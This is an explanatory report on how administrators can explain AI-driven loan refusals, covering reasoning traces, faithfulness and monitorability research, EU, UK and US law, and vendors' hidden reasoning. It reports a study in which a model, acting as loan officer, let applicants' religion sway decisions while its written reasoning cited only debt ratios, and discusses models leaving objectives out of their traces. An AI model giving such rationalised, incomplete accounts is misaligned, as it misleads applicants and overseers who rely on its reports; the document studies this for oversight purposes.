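# Explanations for autonomous AI decisions: what administrators can learn about a system's reasoning

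## Administrators, automated decisions and kinds of explanation

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide cases about people, or to prepare a decision so fully that a person only has to approve it. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and public agencies to settle benefit claims. The software ranges from fixed checklists to machine-learning models, which derive their rules from patterns in past data instead of getting them from a programmer. An explanation of such a decision is an account of why the system reached it. Researchers have worked on explanations since the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis, but most current models have no such rules to list.

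Administrators, the people who run or answer for an organisation's decision system, usually have to explain its decisions, though most did not build it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey, run with the Financial Conduct Authority, that 196 firms answered. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a digest by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they built and 24% did for systems they bought. For bought systems that firms rated as highly material, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These figures describe only the firms that responded. A firm that buys a system must still answer for it, a lesson Legal 500 draws from the British competition regulator's guidance on customer-facing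 AI agents.

### One refused loan, three questions

In a hypothetical case, an applicant who earns £4,000 a month and pays £1,800 a month on existing debts asks a lender for a loan. The lender's vendor-supplied AI system rejects the application. The only reason given in the refusal letter is that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is 45%, above the limit of 40%. Over the following months, the office manager has to answer questions from the applicant, then from a court where the applicant alleges that religion played a part, and then from an auditor reviewing the lender's decisions as a whole.

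The applicant especially wants reasons they can act on. Suppose the lender also turns down anyone with less than a year in their present job, and the applicant has been there four months. The letter gave a true reason, but if the applicant pays off a debt, brings the ratio down to 38% and applies again, the lender will refuse again. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) measured how often language models write explanations with this fault, testing 20 models on seven rule systems, including US rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing. When a refusal had more than one reason, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full still left the requester refused, whatever they changed about the facts cited. Checking whether the stated reason was correct did no better than chance at identifying these explanations. Refusals with more than one reason may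 be common. Under the food-assistance rules, they made up 2,176 of 3,108 possible refusals, though this counts combinations of circumstances, not real applicants.

A court asks about causes, such as whether the system would have refused the same applicant if the file had not mentioned their religion. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct reason can leave this question unanswered. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, acted as a loan officer on two applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. It did not cite religion in either explanation.

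One such pair could be a fluke, since a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The auditor is looking for a pattern, so she needs many files. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, Arcuschin and colleagues found that the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or roughly 90 extra approvals. No single file would reveal a difference of that size. For the manager in court, however, a pattern across 2,500 files does not establish that religion decided this applicant's case.

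### Three kinds of system

What the manager can find out depends first on the kind of system that made the decision. Lenders have long used scoring models, which turn a fixed set of inputs, such as income, debts and years in the job, into a number. The lender refuses anyone on the wrong side of a cut-off. In the simplest models the number is a weighted sum, so a person can read off the weight given to each input. The models that now lead the benchmarks add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it, so no input has a single weight. Their advantage in accuracy is large enough that institutions are unwilling to give it up, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk. To explain these models' scores, institutions usually use feature attribution, a calculation that divides a score among the inputs after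 the model has produced it.

A scoring model produces no words, so the text of a refusal letter must come from elsewhere. Increasingly, a language model writes it by turning the attributions into prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that fluent text with no basis in the numbers can be more persuasive than the correct account. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) found that language models without access to the attribution rankings were generally poor at identifying the scoring model's real drivers. It recommends using language models to put auditable attributions into prose, not to replace the attribution method.

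A language model can also make the decision itself. It receives the application and the lender's instructions as text, writes some paragraphs of reasoning, and ends with "approve" or "reject". It generates this text a small piece at a time, calculating each piece from the application, the instructions and everything it has written so far, so the same network produces both the reasoning and the decision.

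An agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as retrieving a credit record, reading a document, running a calculation or sending a letter. iTnews' *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes* describes five agents that the Australian bank uses in lending. They classify and read payslips, extract the figures, check them against policy and pass the result to a banker for review. A manager can also check an agent's action log, which records its inputs, the tools it called and its outputs. The log can settle questions that no account of the agent's reasoning would. For example, if an agent mistook the applicant's after-tax pay for pre-tax pay, the ratio would be wrong even if every later step were correct.

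Few lenders let agents make the final decision. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms that completed the British regulators' full survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use them within a year for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes. These figures may understate how much AI determines lending decisions. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks where AI scores borrowers and drafts loan memos, often under rules the banks have not updated. CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* reports that AI has helped the bank cut some decisions on smaller corporate loans from weeks to minutes. A banker who signs off that quickly presumably has little time to redo the analysis, and depends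 on the system's account of the case almost as much as the applicant does.

### Text written before and after the decision

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision produced after the decision is made. Examples include feature attributions, the refusal letter and self-reports. A self-report is the answer a language model gives when a person asks it afterwards why it decided as it did. If the manager asks the system this the next morning, the model generates a new text from whatever the manager supplies, typically the file and the verdict, without looking up what its network did the day before.

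A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer. The trace is raw if nobody has edited it. Because the model calculates its answer partly from this text, a raw trace is better evidence than a self-report of what drove the decision. But it is not a recording of the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two differ. A model asked to divide 24 by 3 may write that it is working out how many times 3 goes into 24. Inside the network, many components work at once. Some may recall the result as a memorised fact, others may recognise the multiplication table for 8, and others may compute the division. A written argument is a single sequence of steps, so it can follow at most one of these routes.

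How much the trace shapes the answer depends on the task. On hard problems, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out the intermediate steps, and then the trace is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept this, but point out that in some experiments models solved problems they had previously failed when they could produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. Some of the benefit of a trace may therefore come from the extra computation and not from the meaning of the words. A loan file with a dozen figures and a clear limit is probably easy enough for a current model to decide without writing anything, so a trace deserves less trust there as an account of how the model reached its decision.

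### Four levels of access

The manager may never see the raw trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an observer can see into four levels, by how close each is to the model's computation. The table illustrates each level with invented wording for the refused loan.

| Level | What it might hold for the refused loan | What can change on the way from the level above |
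|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | The numerical activity of the network as it processes the file | |
| Raw trace | "Ratio 45%, over the limit. Income is rising, so this is close. Wait, the car loan ends in March. Still over today. Refuse." | Influences that the model never put into words are missing |
| Processed trace | "The ratio exceeds the limit, so the application does not meet policy." | Hedges, backtracking and self-corrections drop out; the reasoning can look more coherent than it was, or gain claims with no support |
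| User-facing explanation | "Your debts are too high in relation to your income." | The wording may serve clarity, company policy or persuasion ahead of accuracy |

In this example, the two lower levels omit that the case was close and that a debt was about to end, both of which the applicant could have used. A processed trace is often a reasoning summary, a shortened or rewritten version that the vendor releases in place of the raw text. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on the top two levels, so their list of what a summary or a letter can lose rests on argument. Scoring models fit the scheme awkwardly because they write no trace. A lender that owns one can inspect all of its internal computation, but someone must still explain that computation in words.

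### Faithfulness

A trace can be visible and still be inaccurate. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. The explanation need not mention every internal calculation. They break faithfulness into four conditions.

Causal relevance is whether a single step in the trace affects the decision. If someone changes "the ratio is over the limit" to "the ratio is under the limit" and the model still refuses, that step did not affect the refusal.

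Causal dependence requires that the stated reasoning produced the conclusion, rather than justifying a conclusion reached for another reason. Suppose an earlier clerk had typed "recommend decline" into the file. A model might follow the note and then write an argument about debt. Each sentence of the argument could be correct even though the refusal came from the note.

To be complete, the account must disclose every factor that was critical to the outcome. The trace is incomplete if it omits a sentence about religion that helped determine the decision. It is also incomplete if it gives only the ratio when the short time in the job counted as well.

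Soundness means that the reasoning meets the proper standards of logic, arithmetic or law. A trace that divides the debts by the wrong income figure, for example, is unsound. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. It seems better for administrators to consider soundness separately from the other conditions. An unsound trace is valuable evidence in court if it accurately shows how the model went wrong. A sound argument that had nothing to do with the refusal is more dangerous, because readers have no reason to doubt it.

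One objection is that people also rationalise, yet nobody holds human loan officers to this standard. Barez and colleagues reply that people in critical roles are cross-examined against documents and other direct evidence, whereas readers often accept traces without such checks. They add that training can lead a model, deliberately or by accident, to leave an objective out of its written reasoning, and that researchers may inspect a network's internals in ways that would not be allowed with a person's thoughts. The first point matters most to a lender, which can compare a trace with the file and the action log but seldom has access to the network. In experiments, the share of traces that pass tests of faithfulness varies widely between models and tasks.

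### Monitorability

An administrator may want a trace only as a way to notice problems. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a given kind of monitor, human or machine, can detect it from the trace or the output more accurately than a simple baseline does, on cases held back for the test. Suppose religion makes the difference in 3 of every 100 refusals. A compliance officer who never opens a trace and always answers "religion played no part" is right 97% of the time, so a trace reader with 95% accuracy does not beat the baseline.

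Faithfulness depends only on the relation between the trace and the computation, while monitorability also depends on who is reading the trace and what they are looking for. Li and colleagues give an example of each property without firm evidence of the other. In one study, they added to exam questions a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A monitoring model correctly identified whether the claim had swayed the answer in all 22 test cases. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, and seven attempts to locate the responsible part of the network failed, so the faithfulness of the traces remained unknown. In the other study, a panel of three language models judged another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. Suppressing an internal signal linked to one stated step changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals, which is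 some evidence that the step mattered. But the panel graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, while giving every analysis the most common grade would have scored 53%. These samples are enough to show that success on one property does not guarantee the other, but too small to show how often a trace has one without the other.

A partly unfaithful trace can still be worth reading if the problem sometimes shows up in it. In the loan test, Arcuschin and colleagues found that religion was mentioned in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. An officer who relied on the traces to find those cases would have missed most of them.

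Li and colleagues propose that anyone relying on a trace should state which property they claim and which links in the evidence they have tested. In their example, a university checks whether a tutoring assistant defers to false authority. The exam-question study would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. A lender with equivalent evidence could use traces to select files for a second look, but would have no basis for telling a court that a trace shows what caused a refusal.

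## What the law requires administrators to explain

The lender in the loan case must explain its refusal even if nobody on its staff understands the model. What it must tell the applicant depends on the country and, in the European Union, on how much of the decision the software made. The EU's rules are the most detailed, so we first assume the lender is an EU firm.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

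The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 22 also bars automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as data about religion, unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

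Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people the right to an explanation. Anyone may ask a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. A lender that buys its software is normally still the controller, so it cannot refer applicants to the vendor for an explanation.

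Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, lenders have an incentive to involve a person. If a banker really weighs the file, the decision falls outside Article 22, and the duty to explain its logic probably falls away too. European data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines that a token signature is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, keeping or ending a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox. Credit bureaus therefore can't escape Article 22 in such cases by arguing that they only calculate the score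 while the bank decides. A lender whose bankers nearly always follow the system's recommendation would probably struggle to present its decisions as human ones.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, creates a broader right for consumer loans. A consumer may demand an explanation and a human review whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision.

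### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the main judgment on what "meaningful information" must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was too little for her to understand how the score was produced. The company supplied nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had done enough.

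CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. There was reason for suspicion, because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unfit for a €10 contract.

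The CJEU ruled that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. It derived this right from the purpose of Article 22, because nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must give this explanation even if the calculation is complex. The explanation must be concise, use plain language, and let the person understand which of their data the company used.

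Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. In the loan case, if the lender's model consists of several hundred small decision trees, the vendor could print them all, and the applicant could in principle recalculate the score by hand without noticing that having only four months in the job had counted against them. A complete list of operations, from reading the payslip to comparing the total with a cut-off, would obscure the same fact. The CJEU suggested that, for credit profiling, a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation. The lender's letter would fall short of this because it left out the short time in the job.

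The word "actually" in the ruling matters as much as the demand for plain language, since a short and readable account can be false. But the judgment gives CK few means of checking whether the account she receives is true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to verify that the decision really rested on it. The CJEU replied that she may verify her personal data under a separate part of Article 15, and that the company must explain why the assessment it sent to the operator differed from the one it had shown her. It did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. Someone in her position therefore has a right to a true explanation, but may need a regulator or a court to establish whether the explanation she was given is true.

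The judgment concerned a scoring formula, which the company's own staff could look up. A language model's decision is harder to explain, because the office manager can describe the instructions, the contents of the file and the lender's policy, but not how the network combined them. Since complexity is no excuse, she cannot just reply that the model is opaque. The judgment does not settle whether a description of the model's instructions and inputs would count as the procedure actually applied.

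### Trade secrets and the SCHUFA ruling

Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a firm making such a claim must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that EU law does not allow a general exclusion like Austria's, which denied access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret.

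Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the same issue on 21 October 2026, in four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA. The claimants had asked in 2023 how SCHUFA calculated their scores. It sent them their stored data, the scores it had passed to its customers over the previous year, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the written judgments, the bureau cannot refuse further detail just by calling its method a business secret. If a score determined whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed those ratings against each other.

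SCHUFA nevertheless won its appeals, because the lower court in Dresden had not established that the scores harmed the claimants, and that court must now hear the cases again. According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), a claimant need only show that a contract fell through around the time SCHUFA supplied the information. In Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*, Martin Baumann, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, says that requiring proof of harm first would gradually hollow out the right of access. He has a point, since people often ask for an explanation to find out whether a score harmed them. The presumption does lighten the burden, because an applicant refused shortly after the lender fetched the score needs no inside knowledge to meet it.

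Reuters also reported that a German law due to take effect on 20 November 2026 would oblige SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not the score had done harm. SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026 that was meant to be easier to follow, but it may still leave people puzzled. Over the next three months, vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, analysed cases from advice centres in which people's scores had dropped although their finances and payment habits had not changed, and they could not find out why. People who seek advice are not a representative sample, so these cases cannot show how common the problem is.

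The office manager's duty to explain weights is technically hard to meet if her system is a tree-based model or a language model, because these models have no single weight for each input. She would need a method such as feature attribution to estimate how much each kind of data counted, and the estimate could be wrong.

### The Uber fine

Explaining a forbidden automated decision does not make it lawful. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over how it had cut off drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers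 too little about these automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the French regulator's own account, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), gives the "complete absence of human intervention" as the reason the decisions fell under Article 22.

Uber has appealed. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and points to the human reviews in its policies, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report. It also argues that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If the appeal depends on whether people took part in the decisions, records of who reviewed each case and what they could change will matter more than any explanation of the algorithm.

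### The EU AI Act

The GDPR protects people whose data a firm uses, while the EU AI Act regulates AI systems and also gives the lender rights against its vendor. The Act's strictest duties cover high-risk systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. Under the Act, the vendor in the loan case is the "provider", the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the lender is the "deployer", the organisation that uses it.

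| Article | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. Supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, what the system can provide to explain its output |
| 14 | Provider, through the design | The people overseeing the system | Enable them to understand its limits, interpret its output, resist over-reliance, override it and stop it |
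| 26 | Deployer | People affected, and regulators | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers with authority, keep logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people that the system helps decide about them |
| 86 | Deployer | The person affected | On request, explain clearly the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so a banker's genuine review would not remove the duty to explain. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it requires less than the CJEU did, since an account of the system's role and the decision's main elements need not describe how the system arrived at its output.

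The duties on vendors are limited. Under Article 13, the instructions have to describe the system's means of explaining its output only "where applicable", and these articles do not oblige a vendor to hand over a raw reasoning trace. The logs record events so that people can trace how the system operated, but they need not contain any reasoning. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a dispute. If the loan applicant sues a year later, a lender that kept its logs only for that period may have no logs to show the court.

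A lender can also become a provider without intending to. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess borrowers, it changes the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 25 then gives it the provider's duties. It would have to write the instructions and design the oversight for a model whose inner workings it cannot see.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13, 14 and 26. Under the new text of Article 113, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, these sections apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI under Annex I, which deals with regulated products such as medical devices. The recitals of the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital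 Omnibus on AI* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory structures.

Article 86 may already apply. Steptoe's law firm note *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that dates the amendments did not address are unchanged, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, would keep the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could argue that Article 86 therefore covers no systems until December 2027. A cautious lender would answer requests now, since the GDPR may already require much of the same information.

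The 2026 amendments also help with the auditor's question. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as religion, to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The amendments extend this permission to deployers, so a lender may use such data to test for bias where strictly necessary. The permission does not let the lender use an applicant's religion to decide on the loan.

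### British and American rules

A British lender has more freedom to automate than one in the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, and firms may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as religion. When firms automate a significant decision, they must give the person information about it, let them make representations, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. People also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, but it does not bind them.

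American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever technology they use to decide. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

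The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring model. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the applicant got 10 points for debt ratio against an average of 30, 5 for time in the job against an average of 20, and 18 for income against an average of 20. The shortfalls are 20, 15 and 2, so the notice would list debt ratio and time in the job. That is more useful than the one-reason letter, though it still would not tell the applicant how much either factor would have to change.

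The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stressed in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether a circular still stands before citing it. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not the circulars stand.

### Reasons in law and causes in the machine

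All these rules require reasons, but people disagree about whether the stated reasons must be what caused the decision. In administrative law, which governs public bodies, a statement of reasons sets out the facts the official found, the rule that applied and how applying the rule to those facts led to the outcome. A court then checks whether the facts have support and the rule is lawful. It seldom asks about the official's actual thought process. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that litigants should not have questioned a cabinet secretary about how he had reached his conclusions. Administrative law doesn't cover private lenders, but the argument applies equally to them.

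Its defenders can make a strong case. A cause does not justify a decision. An official's tiredness might explain a refusal, but it gives no ground for it. An applicant who is given a legal reason can dispute it by showing that the income figure was wrong, or that the 40% limit breaks a consumer protection rule. A perfect map of the network's activity would not let them do this. If the applicant's ratio is 45% and the limit is lawful and binding, the refusal is correct whatever happened inside the model.

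The opposing argument is that a justification which did not drive the decision leads the applicant to contest the wrong thing. Even if the applicant refutes it, the lender can refuse again on another ground because the real cause remains. Language models make this problem worse because they can very easily write a fluent justification for either outcome. Courts sometimes reject reasons that were not genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back the US government's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the official reason was contrived.

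Discrimination law goes further and makes the cause of a decision the central issue. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a lender discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably because of religion. Unconscious motivation is enough, as the House of Lords ruled in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), a race discrimination case. Once an applicant proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the lender has to show that religion played no part. A lawful reason in the refusal letter would not by itself prove this.

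If the lender in the loan case refuses everyone above the 40% limit, religion cannot have changed the outcome for an applicant at 45%, and the legal reason answers the court's question as well as the applicant's, though the letter should still have mentioned the time in the job. But in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the model treated the same ratio as a reason to refuse one application and as acceptable in another. If the lender's system behaves like that, the ratio is a true and lawful reason that did not decide the outcome, and the court needs to know why the lender accepted high ratios from other people. The manager can start to investigate without examining the network, by searching past files for loans approved at ratios above 40%.

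If the law demanded a complete causal account of each decision, no lender using a language model could supply one, and applicants might get either no explanation or an invented one. But a court hearing a discrimination claim only needs to know whether one particular factor made a difference to the decision.

### The comparison with human officials

Some defenders of automated decisions reply that humans are equally opaque. A loan officer cannot observe her own neurons, and people often give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they chose as they did. The law reviews human decisions without neuroscience, using written reasons, appeals, records and comparisons between similar cases, and it could apply the same tools to software. Holding software to a higher standard than the person it replaces would be a double standard, they argue, and could deprive applicants of a system that is more consistent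 and less biased than the human officer.

The argument counts against banning a system merely because nobody can trace its whole computation. It is a weaker reason to accept the system's own account of itself, which, as Barez and colleagues pointed out, is often not cross-examined as a person's would be. A mistake in a widely used model can also affect every lender that buys it, whereas one officer's prejudice affects only the files that officer handles.

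Software is also easier to test than a person in one important respect. If the office manager has kept the file and the vendor still runs the same version of the model, she can rerun the application many times with the applicant's religion removed. A loan officer cannot decide the same application again with no memory of the first attempt. So even if the network is as opaque as a brain, a court can reasonably expect the lender to produce causal evidence that it could never have obtained from a human officer.

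## What AI vendors let their customers see

The manager in the loan case can test a system by rerunning it, but she can read its reasoning only if somebody releases the text. A firm that sells lending software often builds it on a language model from a larger company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These three companies run their best models on their own computers and sell access over the internet. Customers of these models pay for the reasoning but don't receive it. A lender that buys through a software firm cannot get more of the reasoning than that firm does.

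### Reasoning summaries

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's developer documentation as of November 2026, customers cannot see the raw chain of thought of its Claude models under any setting. They can ask for a reasoning summary, which a different model writes. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so it cannot correct any mistakes in it. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas but gives no figures on how often it does. On most current models, including the whole Claude 5 generation, customers get no summary unless they request one. A lender whose developers left that setting at its default probably has no summaries of the reasoning behind its past decisions.

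OpenAI has similar rules for its GPT models. It does not release raw reasoning and provides summaries only on request, and for its latest models it may first require customers to verify their organisation. Gemini returns only the final output by default, with summaries optional, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Buyers can easily expect more than they will get. For example, Google Cloud's *Thinking*, written for business customers, first offers a view of "the full thinking process" in the Agent Studio tool, but later explains that the panel holds a summary.

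A customer who requests a summary may still get an empty field. Current Claude models determine how much to reason and may skip it on a simple request, and Gemini sometimes reasons too little to produce a summary. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells access to Claude, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that some models accept the request for a summary but return no reasoning text. An empty field therefore doesn't prove that the model decided without reasoning. For OpenAI and Google models, the customer can check the usage record that comes with each response, which gives the amount of reasoning.

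A lender might try to get round these rules by telling the model to include its internal reasoning in the answer. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic's service may refuse such a request. Asking for the reasons for a decision is presumably acceptable, but the lender then receives text that the model wrote for a reader rather than the trace itself.

### One request, step by step

Google's documentation includes a sample response to a logic puzzle about three people living in houses of different colours. The customer's software sends the puzzle and asks for a summary. Vendors measure and bill text in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. The puzzle takes up 62 tokens, and the model generates 297 tokens of reasoning and then a 171-token answer.

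| Text | Tokens | Does the customer pay for it? | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 62 | Yes, as input | Its own text |
| Raw reasoning | 297 | Yes, as output | The token count and an encrypted "signature" |
| Summary | Not counted | No separate charge | Readable text, because the customer asked for it |
| Answer | 171 | Yes, as output | The full text |

The customer pays for 468 generated tokens but cannot read 297 (63%) of them. The signature is an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning. If the customer's software manages the conversation itself, it must send the signature back unchanged with the next message so the model can continue from where it stopped.

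Anthropic and OpenAI both charge for reasoning that the customer doesn't see. Declining Anthropic's summary of the reasoning makes the response arrive sooner but does not reduce the price. An OpenAI customer who sets a low token limit may pay for reasoning and get no answer, because the model can reach the limit before it writes anything visible.

In the loan case, the lender may have a complete copy of the reasoning in its own files but be unable to read it. Anthropic can decrypt the copy, and its server does so whenever a customer sends it back to continue a conversation. But the documentation describes no way for a customer to have it decrypted for a dispute. A court could conceivably order Anthropic to decrypt it. That is a reason to keep the encrypted blocks with the loan application, but a weak one, because nobody has promised that they will still be readable when the case is heard.

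The encryption also prevents an investigator from keeping the model's reasoning, changing one fact in the file, and seeing whether the model still refuses. On Anthropic's newest models, changing an earlier message makes the reasoning after it fail a check, and the request can end in an error. OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onwards discard the reasoning after such a change. The investigator has to rerun the whole application with the changed fact, and the model then reasons from scratch.

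### Why vendors hide the trace

Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", but does not specify the misuse. One likely concern is distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's output so that it imitates the stronger one. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, explains in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that raw traces are especially good material for this. OpenAI removes the encrypted reasoning when a customer moves a conversation to another family of models or another organisation, and calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation".

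OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to models that anyone can download, gives a further reason for withholding raw traces. They may contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions, so developers should not show them to end users. This is a good reason to keep a trace from the loan applicant, but it hardly applies to the lender, which wrote the instructions and has to answer for the outcome.

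Customers have objected that they cannot audit a model's reasoning without being able to read it. In 2025 Google replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio, its tool for developers, with summaries. Developers protested on the company's forum, in a thread titled *Massive Regression*. VentureBeat quoted one who could no longer "accurately diagnose any issues" and another who had to guess why the model had failed. Google's staff largely accepted the complaint. One employee conceded in the thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging and for checking the model's assumptions. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager, said that very few users of the consumer app read the reasoning, but that its value to developers was clear. He could imagine raw reasoning becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as the systems did more of their work in that reasoning. More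 than a year later, Google still offers only summaries, according to its documentation.

Kambhampati doubts that access to raw traces would help most people. He told VentureBeat that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with a visible trace, had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while working on a simple planning problem. He suggested that vendors may have hidden their traces partly out of embarrassment. He expects readers to find summaries easier to follow, but questions how far they reflect what the model did. He points out that a teacher may solve a problem with many false starts and then present a clean solution to the class.

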